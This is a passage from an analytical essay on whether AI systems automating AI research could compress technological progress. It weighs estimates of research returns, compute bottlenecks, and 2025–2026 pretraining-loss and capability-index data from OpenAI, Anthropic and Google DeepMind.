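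Eth and Davidson give a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though physical limits would slow progress before that. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

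For a given r, crowding makes the acceleration more gradual. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the previous one when there is no crowding, and 79% as long when L is 0.5.

The threshold applies only to technologies that do their own research. Improving solar panels doesn't produce more solar researchers, so solar research would accelerate only if better AI supplied more researchers every year. Its pace would then depend partly on r for AI software.

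Even if r rises above 1, it may not stay there. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", which end when AI has improved the parts of a process that it is good at improving. Suppose training a model consists of two computations that each account for half of the cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if that computation became free, the cost of training would only halve, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. The paper also makes a rough calculation, based partly on reported speed-ups at AI companies, that the current feedback is about 60% as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. It finds signs that the feedback is getting stronger.

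### The case for strong compression

The case for a large effect starts with how many AI researchers existing chips could run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

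This assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need about as much computation to run as today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of human thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. They expect later gains in efficiency to reduce the computation needed.

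For the reasons above, progress speeds up less than in proportion to the workforce. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put the initial speed-up of software progress at 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8. If other fields got the same effective jumps, the paradigm in the example would last 12.5 years with the lowest figure, 4.9 with the median and 1.5 with the highest.

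Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r. To estimate it, Eth and Davidson compare the growth of research with trends in software efficiency, which they estimate has been doubling about every six months. For image recognition they report an r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They then allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after training, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. All these gains came while computing power was growing quickly, so they use their judgement to lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

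Several estimates for particular fields have central values within that range. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares them:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, cost of training | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

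The second row is Tadepalli's own estimate, which uses the cost of running models because that cost determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Davidson and Houlden's median, 1.2, is also close to the threshold.

Tadepalli's second condition is that AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks. Otherwise the tasks that only humans can do would eventually slow the rest of the research. The estimate for this condition is 3.45, also against a threshold of 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw their inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need, so it doesn't address one of the main objections.

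If r is below 1, the effect on AI's own paradigm could be quite modest, because AI research already grows so quickly. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold jump in the number of researchers is equivalent to at most 2.7 years of the old trend, compared with 23 years in a field where effort grows by 10% a year.

The formula behind all these estimates is also open to some doubt. Eth and Davidson justify a constant r partly with experience curves, which track cumulative production. They note that research on transistors and solar panels also grew exponentially. But when growth is steady, almost any measure, including calendar time, would fit such curves, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if research suddenly multiplied and production didn't.

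### When experiments need computing power

AI researchers learn a great deal from experiments, which need chips. If labour multiplies and the stock of chips doesn't, the extra researchers may have to wait to run their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes this idea to its extreme and treats computing power for experiments as the only input to better algorithms. Under that assumption, extra labour has no effect, and the paradigm in the example still lasts 17.9 years.

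The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is below 1, the pace of research has a ceiling however much labour there is, but at 1 or above there is no ceiling. The table shows how much the pace would rise with a fixed stock of chips, assuming that labour and computing power have equal weight and that there is no crowding.

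| Elasticity of substitution | Labour rises 10-fold | Labour rises 1,000-fold | Labour is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |

The elasticity matters much less for a tenfold increase in labour than for a thousandfold one, except when it is close to zero. With ten times the labour, the paradigm in the example lasts 11.1 years at an elasticity of 0.71 and 7.3 years at 2.58. With a thousand times the labour, it lasts 7.1 years at the lower elasticity and about two months at the higher one.

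Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for AI research. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour can replace computing power fairly easily.

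Their second model uses the number of experiments close in size to the largest AI models. It gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would be useless without more large experiments. The two results differ because the largest AI models grew faster than the price of computation fell, so each large experiment became more expensive even though computation became much cheaper.

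The data are not good enough to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which leaves little basis for estimating how companies trade them off against labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

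Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, instead use each input's share of spending. They estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing, so if the elasticity is 1, labour has an exponent of only one third. Ten times as much labour then raises research input 2.2-fold, and with fixed chips r has to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates in the table above are all below 3. This is a strong argument for weaker compression, though spending shares describe today's research and could change if labour became almost free.

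For research in general, computing and equipment seem to matter less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an exponent of 0.7 for cognitive labour, because labour makes up about 70% of US research and development spending. A tenfold increase in labour would then raise research input fivefold, and the paradigm in the example would last 6.9 years, ignoring crowding.

### Ways around the shortage of chips

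Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that estimates from the rest of the economy overstate how much computing power would limit AI software progress. Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Applied to AI research, this implies that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. The paper argues that this limit is implausibly low, since such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. More efficient algorithms would also let them run more experiments on the same chips.

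One possible objection is that only large experiments count, and that these get no cheaper as the largest models grow. Forethought's note replies that progress hasn't slowed over the past decade, even though the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. This is a good argument against large experiments being the only input. It doesn't show that labour alone could replace them, since the number of researchers and the computing power for smaller experiments both grew over the same period.

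There is some evidence that better judgement can get more research out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, the ability to choose and design useful experiments. Its results imply that the same experimental computing power becomes twice as productive with each 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks. This estimate assumes that gains on the test carry over fully to research at leading companies, where the problems may be quite different.

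Forethought's note gives only a 10% to 40% chance that AI software could improve in less than a year, without new hardware, by the equivalent of 100,000 times more training computation. Shortages of computing power would probably slow progress little at first, but much more once software had improved by several orders of magnitude. A paradigm with limited room for improvement might be exhausted before then.

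### Steps that researchers cannot do in parallel

Even with plenty of chips, some research has to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, try them and build on the results. Trammell argues that today's tools limit how much research a field can usefully absorb at any moment, and that raising this limit is itself a research problem.

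A fixed limit is a stronger constraint than ordinary crowding. With L at 0.5, a millionfold increase in researchers still multiplies effective effort by a thousand. With a fixed limit, the same increase might multiply effective effort by ten at most. Past estimates of L may not reveal the limit, because fields have usually had too few researchers to reach it. But AI researchers that share code and results instantly could raise the limit considerably. Trammell expects an explosion to happen if the limit rises as fast as research inputs, to happen more slowly if the limit lags behind them, and not to happen if the limit rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth.

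Training is the most obvious delay in AI itself, because the largest models take months to train. If each generation takes four months and has to finish before the next can start, there can be only three a year. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. If the first run took four months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into 16 months. Training time therefore seems more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent it, although if no run could take less than a month, there could never be more than twelve generations a year.

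### Training compute as another clock

Some improvements in AI also depend on the scale of training, so growth in computing power might explain progress that people have attributed to research. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed to perform as well as before. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at that scale.

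They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the main design for language models before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 8-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. When they extended these trends to the largest models of 2023, switching to transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at larger scales, gave a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes made up 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct.

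The computing power used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth, rather than the passing of time or a steady flow of new ideas, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. Training compute would then be another candidate for what determines how long a paradigm lasts. If it does determine this, ten times as many researchers with the same chips would shorten a paradigm much less than the research-effort view predicts.

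However, they extrapolate a very long way. Their largest model had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), thousands of times fewer than the largest models of 2023, and small errors in the measured trend have a big effect over that distance. They estimate that transformers were already about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2017, so much of the gain didn't depend on later growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the progress may instead have come from better training data.

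Scale-dependent algorithms could inflate estimates of r, because companies won't be able to increase training compute nearly as fast as AI labour. Davidson (2026) accepts this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but uses a hypothetical example to argue that the error is small. In the example, a company trains a model with 10^25 arithmetic operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient.

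Part of that gain comes from training at a larger scale. The company can remove this part by training a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this smaller model, the gain at a fixed scale is 2.5-fold. The error from ignoring scale is modest here because computing power tripled between the two measurements. It could be much larger over a decade in which computing power grew a thousandfold or more.

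This is a good answer to the claim that scale explains nearly everything, but it leaves more doubt about whether r is above the threshold of 1. On a logarithmic scale, the corrected gain is 24% smaller than the original one. The same correction would reduce an r of 1.26 to 0.96 and an r of 1.07 to 0.81, but an r of 1.89 would fall only to 1.44. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements needed to replace the invented numbers.

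The correction also doesn't address how researchers find new algorithms. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that each increase in computing power may have made new easy improvements possible, and that these would run out if computing power stopped growing. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependent algorithms can support an argument for or against an explosion, depending on the model.

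### The same jump under different clocks

The paradigm discussed earlier would last another 17.9 years on its old trend. The table shows its remaining life after a tenfold increase in research labour.

| What progress depends on | Without crowding | With crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 17.9 years | 17.9 years |
| Half time, half research effort | 8.8 years | 13.2 years |
| Research effort | 4.1 years | 9.5 years |

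The middle row assumes that half of the yearly progress on the old trend comes with time and half with research. The even split comes from the wartime data on production experience, so applying it to research is only an illustration. Under the production view, the paradigm would also last 17.9 years unless the new research led factories to make more.

Under the mixed clock with crowding, a tenfold increase in researchers shortens the paradigm's remaining life by only about a quarter. A field could add many AI researchers and still take more than a decade to exhaust its current approach.

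Exhausting a paradigm sooner doesn't necessarily bring the next one sooner. Suppose a successor would be ready in 17.9 years at the old pace, and all the new researchers work on the existing paradigm. They exhaust it in 4.1 years, and the field then waits nearly 14 years for the successor. If the search for a successor also has 50 years of work left and its effective effort rises 3.2-fold, that wait falls to 5.4 years. The whole sequence shortens by as much as the old paradigm does only if the search speeds up equally.

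Finding a successor to the current design may be harder to speed up than improving it. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain, so a field that only refined its existing design would miss most of the progress. They also warn that a design that works much better at large scale can look unremarkable or even inferior in small experiments. Many AI researchers with few chips might therefore quickly run out of ways to improve the current design and fail to recognise its replacement.

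## What AI developers' data from 2025 and 2026 show

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents took over a growing share of the work at companies that build AI models, so research effort there probably began to grow faster. Recent AI development is therefore a natural place to compare the calendar view with the effort view. Progress has sped up by some measures, but AI labour is only one of several possible causes, and the broadest measure of capability shows no break in trend in 2026.

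### What each view predicts

If progress follows calendar time, it should stay on its old trend however much research AI systems do. If it follows research effort, the trend should steepen once effort grows faster than it used to.

How much the trend should steepen depends on crowding. To double the pace of progress immediately, a company needs twice as much research labour if crowding is negligible, and four times as much if effective effort grows only with the square root of labour. Keeping the pace doubled is harder, because a one-time increase in effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Tadepalli estimates that research staff are already growing 2.4-fold a year, so labour would have to grow about 5.8-fold a year (2.4 squared) for progress to stay twice as fast.

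The production view yields no clear prediction here, because a developer learns very little from serving one more copy of a model, and there is no agreement on what else to count as a unit of production.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text, before later training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using this measure, which he also calls log-perplexity, to compare progress between companies, and published OpenAI's own record on 22 November. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 options.

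Those two values are close to the ends of the published record. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and takes just under one at the new rate. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open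 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the ratio between the two rates anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

Any steepening is surprising, because loss curves normally flatten. In the usual scaling laws, loss has a floor, and each doubling of training computation removes a fixed percentage of the loss above it. If the floor were 0.5, removing a tenth of the loss above it would lower the loss by 0.04 when the loss is 0.9, but by only 0.026 when it is 0.76. So if computation grows steadily and nothing else changes, the loss should fall more and more slowly. Something must have grown faster than before, unless the measurements are misleading.

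However, the slow trend before 2026 was not very steady. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then hardly at all for almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and dates the renewed improvement from GPT-5.3. The rate of 0.022 a year is therefore an average of a sharp drop and a long plateau. If OpenAI had its 0.76 model by the autumn of 2026, loss has fallen by an average of about 0.04 a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, which is about twice the old rate rather than seven times it.

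By late 2025, OpenAI had been making its progress outside pretraining, mainly by training models to reason. Someone who plotted these losses against time might well have concluded that pretraining was exhausted, much as IBM did with its old disk-drive materials. But one part of a technology may stop improving only because researchers are working on another part.

The measurements are also open to some doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase calls an artefact unlikely but adds that the figures may not correct for a change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. GPT-4o's longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the model would look worse than it was and the plateau would look too flat. This change could not explain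 a fall that began two years later, but a shift towards more code in the training data could, since the test sample is code.

### AI labour, a larger run or a backlog

AI research labour is the explanation that would best support the effort view. OpenAI's researchers were using agents heavily by 2026, when loss began to fall quickly. But training a large model takes months, so a model released in March 2026 mostly used ideas that people had by the end of 2025, when agents were less capable and OpenAI had used them for less time. AI labour is therefore a more plausible cause of the continued fall later in 2026 than of its start.

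gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no AI labour at all. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that its human researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power it had not yet exploited in a few progressively larger runs. gw infers a gap of five or six months between Spud and the later model behind OpenAI's mathematics results, long enough for a large run if outside estimates of three to four months are right.

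gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". That seems fair. It explains the plateau as well as the fall, whereas AI labour explains only the fall.

Part of gw's account fits the effort view, since the accumulated improvements came from research. But that research took two years, so the improvements fit the calendar-time view too. The account implies that steady progress was released late, and doesn't show whether more researchers would have made progress faster.

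The larger training runs are harder to count as research effort. Computing power used for experiments can count, but a final training run mostly applies what a company has already learned from them. Better data may also explain some of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly public training recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tested, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Finding and filtering data is research in a broad sense, but companies can also buy data, and the number of researchers doesn't reflect those purchases.

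### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's record is a useful comparison because it lacks OpenAI's long plateau. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then.

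This somewhat supports gw's explanation. If AI labour were the main cause of OpenAI's bend, Anthropic should show a similar bend, because its researchers also use agents heavily. If a backlog caused it, the bend should be largest at the company that had stalled. But Anthropic's loss probably sped up somewhat too, and a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain that.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doubts that loss alone is a good measure of progress. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for doing them well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures behind his argument. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

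| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite a clearly lower loss, so judging progress by loss would have made GPT-4.5 seem the bigger advance.

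oaoage also reports Kaplan's warning that a company can change its loss figures by adjusting the mix of training material or the format of the test. This matters less for a record that a company kept for its own use than for one that regulators or competitors might rely on.

### The capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which should capture both pretraining and reinforcement learning, shows a different pattern. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in trend in 2026, either in this index or in one of its own. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported an above-trend score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, but one model isn't enough to establish a new trend.

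In a note of 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that loss and the indices disagree because models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Gains in that skill raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. The balance between loss and this skill has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

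If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI improved mainly through reasoning while its loss was flat, then mainly through pretraining just as reasoning gains slowed. The two would have to offset each other closely to keep the index on a straight line. On the effort view, this could have happened because OpenAI moved some researchers from reasoning to pretraining, which would make loss fall faster without any increase in total effort. Steady overall progress is also consistent with the calendar view.

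A late-2026 entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) points out that the index's slope had already roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. OpenAI's models accounted for most of that change. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling about a year later, in late 2025. Many people have attributed Anthropic's doubling to coding agents, but nobody gave the same explanation for OpenAI's, because agents were not yet good enough in 2024.

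nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. This would explain why each company sped up once and the industry as a whole isn't moving four times as fast as before. It also creates a problem for all the clocks. A new training method arrived, as blue-emitting gallium nitride did in lighting, and the rate changed. Neither the date nor a smooth total of research effort would have predicted when.

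A benchmark index has no natural unit, so a straight-line rise in it over time is weaker evidence of steady progress than a straight line for cost would be. Nobody knows whether going from 160 to 170 takes as much research as going from 130 to 140. If each step takes more research than the last, a straight line implies that research effort is growing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published a separate assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, based on the company's internal data. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) summarises the finding as a rough doubling of the pace of progress, which METR guesses came mostly from AI. This is the best evidence so far for the effort view in AI, because progress sped up while growth in training compute, one of its major inputs, did not.

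Davidson concludes that this counts against the most extreme form of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. More moderate forms, in which compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, remain quite plausible.

But outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted important parts of the assessment, including METR's analysis of several bottlenecks and its account of the non-AI factors that probably contributed in late 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's published graph and found that the points also fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope about 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump alone does not fit the points, as METR had already argued.

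The distinction considerably changes how much extra research the data imply. With square-root crowding, a 1.63-fold rise in pace takes about 2.7 times as much labour, while a doubling takes four times as much. The jump itself could be due to model size rather than research.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report

Google DeepMind's finding is the clearest evidence against a large effect of AI labour. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

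AI can write most of the code without doing most of the research. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the researcher can do at most 43% more work. With square-root crowding, progress would speed up by about 20%. On an index that normally rises 14 points a year, that would add only 1.4 points in the first six months, which would be hard to notice when one new model can beat the last record by five points. DeepMind's result is therefore strong evidence against a doubling of the pace of progress, but it doesn't count much against a moderate speedup.

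On 29 November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Agents may have improved since the October report, which would explain the apparent reversal, but both statements could be true even if nothing had changed. If steady progress needs growing effort, AI might be supplying the additional labour that the company would otherwise have had to hire. The October report was at least based on a measurement, while Kavukcuoglu's statement was an executive's remark in an interview.

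OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its researchers use agents throughout the day, contribute code faster and run more experiments. By its own measurements, the company now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

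A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), "The jagged frontier", appeared in November. It separates inputs, such as spending on agents relative to staff, from outputs, such as experiments and scores on OpenAI's version of the capability index. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

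That last figure comes to almost $6 million over 250 working days, many times the pay of most researchers. If research effort is measured by spending, such a person counts as a large team, but if it is measured by headcount, they count as one researcher. Their useful addition to research is probably somewhere in between.

### How far forecasts have run ahead

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that influential forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do. The usual measure is the task horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. One projection from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam finds that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's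 (about 9 minutes). When he compares estimates for the same models, he still finds the projections 33 and 41 times too high. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

A horizon of 12 minutes at an 80% success rate doesn't really conflict with OpenAI's report that agents finish 46% of tasks lasting several hours. An 80% success rate is much more demanding, and an agent that fails unpredictably on short tasks can still succeed at many long ones. Naam acknowledges other objections, such as the possibility that some of the internal tasks were impossible.

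For the effort view, the critique is useful mainly because it corrects the estimate of research effort. If agents are much less reliable at real research than on benchmarks, AI labour has multiplied effective effort by much less than the number of agents suggests, and the view should predict only a modest speed-up. It would be a mistake to treat DeepMind's steady progress as a test in which research effort rose tenfold. But if supporters of the view can always say afterwards that effort grew too little, no result can count against it.

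### Inputs that rose together

Staff, spending, computing power and AI labour have all grown quickly at these companies, so the problem Sahal identified for production and time now applies to more variables. The calculation below combines Gundlach and colleagues' figure of roughly fourfold yearly growth in training compute with Tadepalli's 2.4-fold growth in staff, which amount to 2 doublings of compute and 1.26 doublings of labour a year. All three rows fit an index that rises by 14 points a year.

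| Points per doubling of compute | Points per doubling of labour | Eventual gain from ten times the labour with compute unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3.5 | 5.6 | 18 points |
| 0 | 11 | 37 points |

The predictions range from no effect to about two and a half years of extra progress, and the steady part of the record can't show which is right. The two growth rates come from different groups of models and companies, so the exact values are illustrative. Even more combinations would fit if data purchases and experimental computing were added.

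This problem applies only partly to Anthropic's record if METR is right that training compute kept growing at its old rate. Hiring and computing for experiments could still have sped up along with AI labour. Davidson writes that the faster progress requires stronger returns to research or more AI labour, unless either of those inputs also accelerated significantly. METR may have seen the figures for them, but they aren't public.

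### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Companies could settle some of these questions with data they probably have. To remove the effect of larger training runs, they could use the test Davidson proposes for algorithms and train a model with 2026 methods and 2025's level of computation. If most of OpenAI's fall in loss remained, scale would not be the main cause. Measuring the loss of every company's models per character instead of per token, on the same unseen text, would also remove the doubts about tokens and make the companies' results comparable.

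Testing gw's explanation requires knowing when researchers found each improvement, not when models came out. If most of Spud's gains come from improvements found in 2024 and early 2025, its release drew on a backlog. It would also help to know whether a person or an agent proposed and tested each improvement, although many will have been joint work.

An experiment would be better still. A company could withhold its best agents from randomly chosen teams for a few months while keeping their computing budgets the same. Because teams share code and results, those teams would benefit from the agents other teams used, and the comparison would understate the agents' effect. But the experiment would vary AI labour without also varying everything else, and no published record isolates AI labour in this way.

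According to oaoage, Anthropic has said it wants to measure how much AI speeds up AI research and that it plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

The next few pretrained models should also help explain why loss has recently fallen faster. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.69 in about five months at the recent rate and in a little over three years at the old one. A company can release a backlog only once, so if gw is right, the fall in loss should slow in 2027 unless much larger training runs sustain it. If AI labour is responsible, loss should keep falling even at a fixed scale of training.
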